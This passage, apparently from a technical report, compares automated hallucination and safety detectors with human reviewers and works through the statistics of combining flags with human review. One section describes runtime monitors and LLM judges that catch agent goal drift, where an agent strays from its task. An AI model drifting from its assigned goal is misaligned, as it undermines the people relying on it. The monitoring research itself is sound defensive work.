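The two models also made different mistakes. In 19 cases, GPT-5 Mini alone rated a summary as sound while Gemini's rating and the original label were both "faulty", and the final label matched GPT-5 Mini's rating in one of them. Gemini alone flagged 31 summaries, and 26 of those were faulty under the final labels. With the final labels in place of the originals, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 86.0% to 90.2%.

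There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, and neither had worked on hallucination before. They saw the original labels and the models' reasons and quoted phrases, but not the experts' reasons for passing a summary, which nobody had recorded. An adjudicator who sees a specific phrase marked as unsupported may well look for reasons to agree.

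The adjudicators initially agreed with each other on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. They discussed the rest, and if they still disagreed, they took the majority of five labels, which were the original label, one from each of the two models and one from each of the two adjudicators. This rule favours the models, because when both models' labels differ from the original and the adjudicators are split, the models' label always wins by three votes to two.

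The number of initial disagreements between the adjudicators limits how large this effect could be. They disagreed at first on five QAGS-C summaries and 17 from SummEval. In the worst case, the models would have jointly opposed the label on all of these, and all would have gone to a vote. The adjudicators would then have agreed with each other and with the models in only 10 of 21 QAGS-C cases and 38 of 63 SummEval cases. Even that would mean many wrong labels, though far fewer than the headline percentages imply.

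Atasoy and colleagues also didn't recheck the summaries where both models agreed with the label, which make up more than four fifths of each collection. If the experts and both models all missed an error, the models' verdicts still count as correct.

A fairer test would keep the reviewers from seeing the software's verdict. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three chief physicians who had not helped write the criteria judged 159 answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro without seeing one another's verdicts or the automated grader's. The pass mark was lenient, though, because the grader only had to reach the lower quartile of the reviewers' scores and so could pass while doing worse than most of them.

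### Checking hospital summaries

The study by Chung and colleagues provides one of the most detailed direct comparisons, because clinicians and the study's detector, VeriFact, judged the same statements. VeriFact searches the patient's notes for up to 50 relevant facts and uses Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, to compare them with the statement. The reference label was the majority label of the three clinicians, and further physicians settled cases that had no clear majority.

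VeriFact's 92.7% agreement with that reference is not directly comparable to the clinicians' 88.5% agreement with each other, although the paper's abstract puts the two figures side by side and suggests that VeriFact is better than the average clinician. The 92.7% is for whole sentences and measures agreement with a majority. The 88.5% is for single claims and measures agreement between individuals, which is harder to achieve.

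The middle column gives a closer comparison, calculated from the published figures. When two clinicians agree and the third dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. The calculation uses this relationship and ignores the few cases in which all three differed.

| Statements from the LLM's summaries | Two clinicians agree | A clinician matches the majority | VeriFact matches the majority |
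|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | about 94% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | about 92% | 92.7% |

The middle column overstates how well the clinicians did, because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority. A fair estimate for a clinician lies between the first two columns. VeriFact is at the bottom of that range for claims and just above the top for sentences. It therefore seems about as good as one clinician, and better than the average clinician only for sentences, if at all.

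VeriFact also had an advantage, because its figures are for the best of many settings, which Chung and colleagues picked using the same labels they used for scoring. Most statements in the LLM's summaries were supported by the notes, so a high rate of agreement mostly shows that VeriFact can identify supported statements. It was poor at telling contradicted statements from ones that the notes don't mention. On the doctors' own summaries, it matched the reference only about 79% of the time, even after the researchers merged those two labels.

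A hospital could use VeriFact to check every summary, a task that would take clinicians far too long. Repeating the study's human labelling would take one person about 40 working weeks. But VeriFact checks only what a summary contains, so it wouldn't detect a missing diagnosis, much as a claim checker could miss the ketoacidosis in the patient messages.

### Grading medical answers

Written criteria can catch omissions, because a criterion may require an answer to include something, such as advice to seek emergency care. In OpenAI's benchmark HealthBench, an LLM grader reads a medical conversation and decides whether the chatbot's answer met each criterion. To test the grader, OpenAI had between two and five physicians make the same decisions, which produced 29,511 judgements on 3,671 conversations.

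The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) gives the score for GPT-4.1, OpenAI's original grader, and *MeditronFO* (2026) gives the other two.

| Judge | Macro-F1 against individual physicians |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.709 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 |
| Physicians, each against the others | 0.672 |

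Here the software and the physicians are compared against the same kind of reference, so the comparison is more even than VeriFact's. Both software graders score slightly higher than the physicians. They match a physician's verdict about as well as another physician does, but this agreement doesn't establish that either of them is right.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* argues that disagreement among physicians limits the score any grader can reach. If two physicians give opposite verdicts on 22.5% of cases, which is about the rate the paper reports, a grader must contradict one of them each time, so it can match at most about 89% of their labels. The physicians' own macro-F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across conversation themes. Cases on which the physicians easily agreed also dominate the average, so a grader could score well overall and still be unreliable on the contested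 cases.

Physicians scored higher than the graders in a smaller test on 52 English HealthBench cases. The graders in *JHealthBench-L* scored between 0.667 and 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. The graders did only slightly worse than Gemma-4-31B had on the full set, so most of the change is in the physicians' score, which was 0.056 higher. With only 852 physician labels, the sample may happen to contain cases on which physicians tend to agree.

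Two graders can match physicians about equally well and still score the same model differently. *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B to grade answers from gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had already assessed with GPT-4.1. Gemma's scores were 6.4 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1's on one part of the benchmark and higher on the other two. A developer who switched graders midway could mistake a higher score from the new grader for an improvement in the model.

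### Searching the web against crowd workers

The best-known comparison on facts about the world tested SAFE, which searches Google before judging each claim. Wei and colleagues (2024) compared its verdicts with crowd workers' labels on about 16,000 claims from biographies, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then looked up the answers for 100 of the disagreements themselves, and judged SAFE right in 76 and the crowd worker right in 19. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

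If every shared verdict was right, these figures would put SAFE's accuracy at about 93% and the crowd workers' at 77%. Both estimates are probably too high, because the researchers rechecked only disagreements, as Atasoy and colleagues did later. The crowd workers had also checked the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who judged the disagreements could search the whole web. A crowd worker who correctly reported that Wikipedia didn't support a claim could therefore be judged wrong because another website did.

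The result shows that software with a search engine can beat paid non-specialists with one source, but not that SAFE would beat a professional fact-checker with time to search. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on newer long answers with human labels, SAFE judged about two thirds of the unsupported claims to be supported.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE can make mistakes because it uses only short excerpts from search results and can run five searches that return much the same text. In one case, repetitive and misleading excerpts led it to accept the claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. A person would probably have found that number suspicious. The paper's own method, BAFE, runs one search per claim, processes the top five results more carefully, and agrees with human annotators more often than SAFE does.

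Search access affects automated judges as well as human reviewers. In *SAGE*, GPT-3.5 estimated the accuracy of its own short answers at 81% when judging from memory and 64% when given search results. Comparing the answers with reference answers gave an accuracy of 63%.

OpenAI ran a similar check on the grader it uses to count factual errors in its models' answers. In the GPT-5 safety report, released in August 2025, human reviewers independently judged claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the reviewers had. This fits the SAFE result, but in both cases the grader's developer decided which judgments were correct.

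### Contradictions

When software outperforms people at finding contradictions, it may be because the people had little reason to be thorough. The automatic checker in *Lost in Stories* found far more of the planted errors than professional novelists did, but the novelists worked quickly and for little pay. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, where the stories were much shorter, English undergraduates were as accurate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

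Length probably explains some of the difference. A person reading 10,000 words has to remember that a character's eyes were green, while software can compare the passages directly.

Neither result applies directly to the shop, whose assistant writes a few sentences at a time. A member of staff could easily see that a 60-day refund period conflicts with a 30-day limit if both appear in the same reply. In a conversation of several hundred turns, the software again has the advantage, although it may flag changes of mind as contradictions.

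### Unsafe answers and broken rules

Detectors of unsafe content tend to be stricter than people. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three annotators reviewed 152 responses, half of which an automated judge had labelled safe and half unsafe. This is how many of the judge's labels each of them reversed:

| Annotator | "Safe" changed to unsafe | "Unsafe" changed to safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 76 |
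| 2 | 0 of 76 | 5 of 76 |
| 3 | 3 of 76 | 15 of 76 |

The judge missed very little by these annotators' standards, and on average about 12% of its flags were false alarms. The third annotator reversed three times as many flags as the second, so a developer who had hired only one annotator could have measured the judge's precision as anywhere from 80% to 93%.

The balanced sample makes the judge's recall look better than it would be in ordinary use. If the judge flagged 500 of 10,000 answers, then at the average rates in the table, about 441 of the flags would be right, but about 166 of the 9,500 answers it passed would be unsafe. Recall would then be 73%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four reversed "safe" labels, but it shows how a small error rate among passed answers can add up when most answers are safe.

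A fair comparison between software and human reviewers on written policies needs trained moderators who know the policy and judge the same items as the software. Neither SafePyramid nor ModerationBench includes such a comparison. However, the researchers who labelled the ModerationBench posts agreed closely with each other, so models' errors on that benchmark aren't just a matter of opinion.

People can be worse judges than software when a rule can be checked by calculation, as the annotators were compared with Gurram's scoring program. For example, software that has the dates can calculate whether a reply breaks the rule "Never approve a refund after 30 days", but it can't calculate whether a reply follows the rule "Be polite to the customer".

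### Toxicity

An expert can't settle whether a comment is toxic by searching for evidence, because the label depends on how readers react. Researchers can still test whether a classifier predicts the majority's view better than a single reader does, but a classifier can outperform the reader on this test without being a good judge of toxicity. If six out of ten readers find a comment toxic, a randomly chosen reader has a 60% chance of matching the majority. A classifier that labels the comment toxic matches the majority every time, even though four in ten readers disagree.

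## How should flags and human review be combined?

A service can use a detector to choose which answers people review. Suppose the shop's assistant writes 100,000 answers and 3% of them are faulty. The shop's detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Sound | 4,850 | 92,150 | 97,000 |
| Total | 7,250 | 92,750 | 100,000 |

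Precision is 2,400/7,250, or 33%, so reviewers find two false alarms for every real fault. That is still much better than reading answers at random, where only one in 33 would be faulty.

### Rarer faults and stricter thresholds

The next table shows what happens if faults are ten times rarer, or if the shop chooses a stricter threshold that lowers recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 1%.

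| Share of answers faulty | Threshold | Flags | Faults caught | Faults missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Original | 7,250 | 2,400 | 600 | 33% |
| 3% | Stricter | 2,770 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 65% |
| 0.3% | Original | 5,225 | 240 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.3% | Stricter | 1,177 | 180 | 120 | 15% |

The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the software blocks every flagged answer, so a false alarm leaves a customer without a good reply. At a fault rate of 3%, the stricter threshold avoids 3,880 false alarms but misses 600 more faults. The original threshold is better if a miss does more than about 6.5 times as much harm as a false alarm (3,880/600). At a fault rate of 0.3%, a miss would have to do about 66 times as much harm for the original threshold to be better.

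If the detector gives a reliable probability $p$ that an answer is faulty, the shop should flag the answer when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where each $C$ is the cost of that mistake. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. A promised voucher and a wrong opening date have different costs, so they should have different thresholds.

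Human review takes time even when the flag is right. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, weighs the cost of a review against that of an undetected error, and its experiments set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an error. At that ratio, and if reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile only when the model's verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. If an error cost 100 times as much as a review, the threshold would be 1%.

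### Finding the faults that nobody flagged

Staff who review only flagged answers cannot find the 600 faulty answers the detector missed. They would see the same 2,400 real faults and 4,850 false alarms if 6,000 answers were faulty and the detector caught only 40% of them.

Published audits can have the same gap. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags, of which 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the checker's mistakes. The rest came from differences between sources or between guideline versions. The checker's precision was therefore 47%, but an audit of flags can't measure recall.

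The shop can estimate its misses by having staff read a random sample of unflagged answers. About 0.65% of unflagged answers are faulty, so a sample of 1,000 would contain six or seven faults. If the staff find six, the best estimate is about 560 misses overall, but the true number could plausibly be from 200 to 1,200, which would put the detector's recall between 66% and 92%. If they read 4,000 and find 26 faults, the range for recall narrows to 73–86%.

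Mixing these unflagged answers with the flagged ones would help reviewers read both equally carefully, because they couldn't tell which were which.

If staff review every flag as well as the sample, they can estimate the fault rate by adding the confirmed faults to the estimated misses. If the sample of 1,000 contains six faults, the estimate is 3.0%, with a range of about 2.6% to 3.6%.

### Estimating the true fault rate

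Many teams don't review every flag and simply report the share of answers that the detector flagged. Here that share is 7.25%, more than twice the true fault rate. The two are related by

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{recall} \times \text{fault rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{fault rate})$$

where specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Solving for the fault rate gives

$$\text{fault rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0725 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.03$$

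Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. With the shop's detector, the flag rate is higher than the fault rate when fewer than 20% of answers are faulty, and lower when more than 20% are. The flag rate also changes less than the fault rate does. If it fell from 7.25% to 6.5%, the fault rate would have fallen by a third, from 3% to 2%.

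In practice the shop has to estimate recall and specificity from a sample that people have labelled. If the true false-positive rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same flags would imply a fault rate of 4.3%. If it were 6%, they would imply 1.7%. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + \dfrac{(1-\pi)^2 s(1-s)}{m_0} + \dfrac{\pi^2 r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r+s-1)^2}$$

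$f$ is the flag rate among $n$ answers, $\pi$ is the corrected fault rate, $r$ is recall and $s$ is specificity. People have labelled $m_0$ sound answers and $m_1$ faulty ones. A random sample of 2,000 answers would contain about 1,940 sound and 60 faulty ones, which gives a 95% range of 1.7% to 4.3% for $\pi$. Almost nine tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so labelling more sound answers would narrow the range most.

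If a detector's recall and specificity are both 55%, the denominator is 0.1, so the correction multiplies any error in the numerator by ten.

### Correcting many automatic labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the labelled sample differently. It measures how far the detector's flag rate differs from the human fault rate in the sample, then subtracts that difference from the flag rate for all answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the estimate as

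$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the flag rate for all answers, $m$ is the number of labelled answers, $\hat{Y}_j$ is 1 if the detector flagged answer $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if a person found it faulty. Suppose the detector flags 145 of the 2,000 labelled answers and people find 60 faulty. The difference is 85/2,000, or 4.25 percentage points, and 7.25% minus 4.25 points is 3%.

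A refined version called PPI++ gives the detector less weight when its labels are noisy. The table compares the methods on the same 2,000 labels, using the published variance formulas.

| Method | Estimate and 95% range |
|---|---|
| Correct for estimated recall and specificity | 3% ± 1.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3% ± 1.0 points |
| Ignore the detector and count the faults in the sample | 3% ± 0.75 points |
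| PPI++ | 3% ± 0.65 points |

Two of the three methods that use the detector give worse estimates than ignoring it, because when faults are this rare, its false alarms add more noise than its 98,000 extra verdicts remove. The first method would beat simple counting only if the detector's recall and specificity were both about 97%. The third method, PPI++, does improve the estimate, but only as much as labelling about 600 more answers would.

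Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough there for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

The advantage of correcting for recall and specificity is that the shop can reuse the correction when the fault rate changes. If the fault rate doubled to 6%, the flag rate would be 9.5%, and the old recall and specificity would still give 6%. Subtracting the old difference of 4.25 points would give 5.25%.

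Reusing the figures is risky if the shop changes its assistant's model. Suppose the fault rate stays at 3%, but the detector wrongly flags 6% of the new model's sound answers. The old figures would then give an estimate of 4.3%, and the shop might reject a model that was just as good.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same values for the judge's recall and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was far worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

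Fiedler recommends that reports state whether a score is raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, whether it used the same labels for several models, and what the judge's error rates were. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods assume that the choice of which answers to label doesn't depend on earlier results. Staff who label whatever looks suspicious would break that assumption.

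### Checking in stages

A service can run cheap rules on every answer, then a small detector, and use a costly LLM judge only on what the detector flags. People then review the faults the judge confirms. Suppose the shop's judge confirms 90% of the real faults it receives and 10% of the false alarms. It would pass 2,160 real faults and 485 false alarms to staff, which raises precision from 33% to 82%. However, missed faults rise from 600 to 840, because the judge rejects 240 real faults in addition to the 600 that were never flagged.

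*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which uses this arrangement for teams of agents, states that the detector saves money only if it costs less per answer than the judge calls it avoids. Its detector avoids 92.75% of judge calls, so nearly any cheap detector would meet that condition.

The gain in precision depends on the judge and the detector making different mistakes. If both made errors on the same misleading phrases, and the judge confirmed half of the detector's false alarms, precision would be only 47%.

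*MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, uses models from different families to try to avoid shared mistakes. The detector Lynx checks every answer, and 36–57% of its flags are right. GPT-5 then rereads each flagged answer and discards those where the assistant merely refused or left something out. The study's hallucination rate leaves out any hallucinations Lynx missed, so it is likely to be somewhat low, although Lynx's recall is high.

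Adding a stronger judge often improves accuracy very little. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that combining the decision model Jev with an LLM judge gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds, because the two tended to be wrong on the same cases. According to the guide, a first stage with near-chance accuracy may also pass 90–100% of cases to the next stage, which removes the savings.

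Cutting costs can also reduce accuracy. *HalluScan* (2026) sent 40% of questions to an entailment classifier and the rest to methods that compare several answers. This cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 compared with using semantic entropy on everything, but AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.634. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) had a better result on a set of summaries, where sending only 10% of cases to an expensive detector preserved most of its accuracy. The first stage was weak at detecting reasoning errors, so a service that needs to catch those would need another way to select cases.

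Repeated flags can help staff decide what to read first. In the cardiology audit, 56% of findings flagged in all four arms of the experiment were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in one arm and 23% of those flagged in two. A second flag therefore did not make a finding more likely to be a hallucination.

### Detectors that catch different faults

The shop could also run a second detector on every answer, rather than only rechecking flagged ones, and review anything that either detector flags. If both had the error rates in the example and their mistakes were independent, they would together catch 96% of faults, but false alarms would nearly double, from 4,850 to about 9,460. If they made identical mistakes, the second detector would add expense without changing which answers were flagged.

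In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) found that two detectors had very different strengths. One was an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a monitor that learned the normal pattern of an agent's steps from successful runs. The monitor uses telemetry such as the tools called, the time taken and a numerical summary of the output. It raises an alarm when the steps differ too much from that pattern, and takes about 0.2 milliseconds to score each one.

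The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift, in which the agent strays from its task, but only 18% of context corruption cases, in which the agent receives corrupted content. The monitor caught all of the context corruption cases in the same runs. Overall, the judge caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs.

The monitor doesn't always achieve a perfect score. Across nine sets of runs, it caught at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document and 5–50% of cases with malformed data. It also needs recalibrating for each model. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen model and used it on a Llama model, it flagged 75% of healthy runs.

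Dubey also simulated using the monitor to decide when to call the judge. Assuming the judge caught 90% of failures, this kept 82% of the detections from judging every step, with 8% of the judge calls. With the real judge's measured error rates, it kept only 43%.

Fixed rules did better than the monitor on tasks with a checkable total. They recalculated the total from the tool results and checked that the agent had made every required call. They caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 correct runs, while the monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63. On 120 later runs, the unchanged rules caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The rules can't detect a wrong but plausible number in the tool results.

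These flags were also useful without human review. When the software returned a failed run to an earlier step and reported the failed check to the agent, the agent succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 16% when it simply tried again.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Flags select answers that are probably faulty, but reviewers' time may be better spent on answers the detector is unsure about. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The AI checker searched the web, judged each sentence 50 times, and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence.

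The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of online workers. But the workers were more accurate on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, with 71.3% right compared with the checker's 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the checker's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

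Showing the workers the checker's search results and quotations from web pages raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdicts was less useful. They helped when the checker was right, but when the checker was wrong, workers did worse than they did without help.

In a later round, showing evidence no longer made a clear difference to the workers' accuracy, and showing the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. By then the workers had more practice and were individually right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%.

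### Do highlights help reviewers?

Highlighting suspect sentences can help people use an answer correctly. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people AI-written answers about fictional companies, along with the source documents, and asked them questions about the facts.

| What readers saw | Questions answered correctly |
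|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Two colours and explanations | 86.9% |

Readers ranked the version with explanations as most useful, although it didn't improve their accuracy. They also opened the source documents less often with explanations than with two colours alone, perhaps because they treated the explanations as a substitute, but the evidence for this is weak.

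The detector in this experiment was unusually good, flagging all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, so the main experiment couldn't show whether readers trust unflagged text too much. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers reversed the labels on half of the answers. Readers got 78.6% of questions right on those, compared with 90.0% on the others. The two groups contained different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

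Highlights had more mixed results for professional translators in *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). The translators corrected machine translations in which the researchers had planted 13 serious errors. Those who saw highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than those who didn't, but they weren't consistently faster. Most said the highlights hadn't helped them find anything they would have missed, and some found them distracting.

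Highlights also changed how much the translators edited and where. Those translating into Italian edited more than twice as much text when they saw highlights. Those translating into Dutch edited about a third less and concentrated on the highlighted words. They may have paid less attention to the rest, though with only three translators per condition in each language, individual habits may explain some of the difference.

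Highlights that mark supporting evidence can make people too trusting. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers were correct, and some saw highlights on the facts the model had used. With highlights, they were about 25% faster and recognised 84% of correct answers, up from 79%, but they caught 55% of wrong answers, down from 72%. At the shop's fault rate of 3%, highlights would raise overall accuracy from 79% to 84%, even though reviewers would miss 45% of the faulty answers instead of 28%.

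When only some text is labelled, readers can trust the unlabelled text too much, a tendency psychologists call the implied truth effect. A participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights doubtful reasoning on web pages, worried that readers would assume the rest of the text was fine. Direct evidence about AI answers is still limited. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, found that nearly all studies measure whether people rely on an answer, but fewer measure whether they check it.

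Highlights can also affect reviewers' labels. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), annotators who started with errors already marked by software ended up with three times as many marked errors as those who started from unmarked text, and gave the translations lower scores. This is another reason to hide the detector's marks from the people who label the shop's samples.
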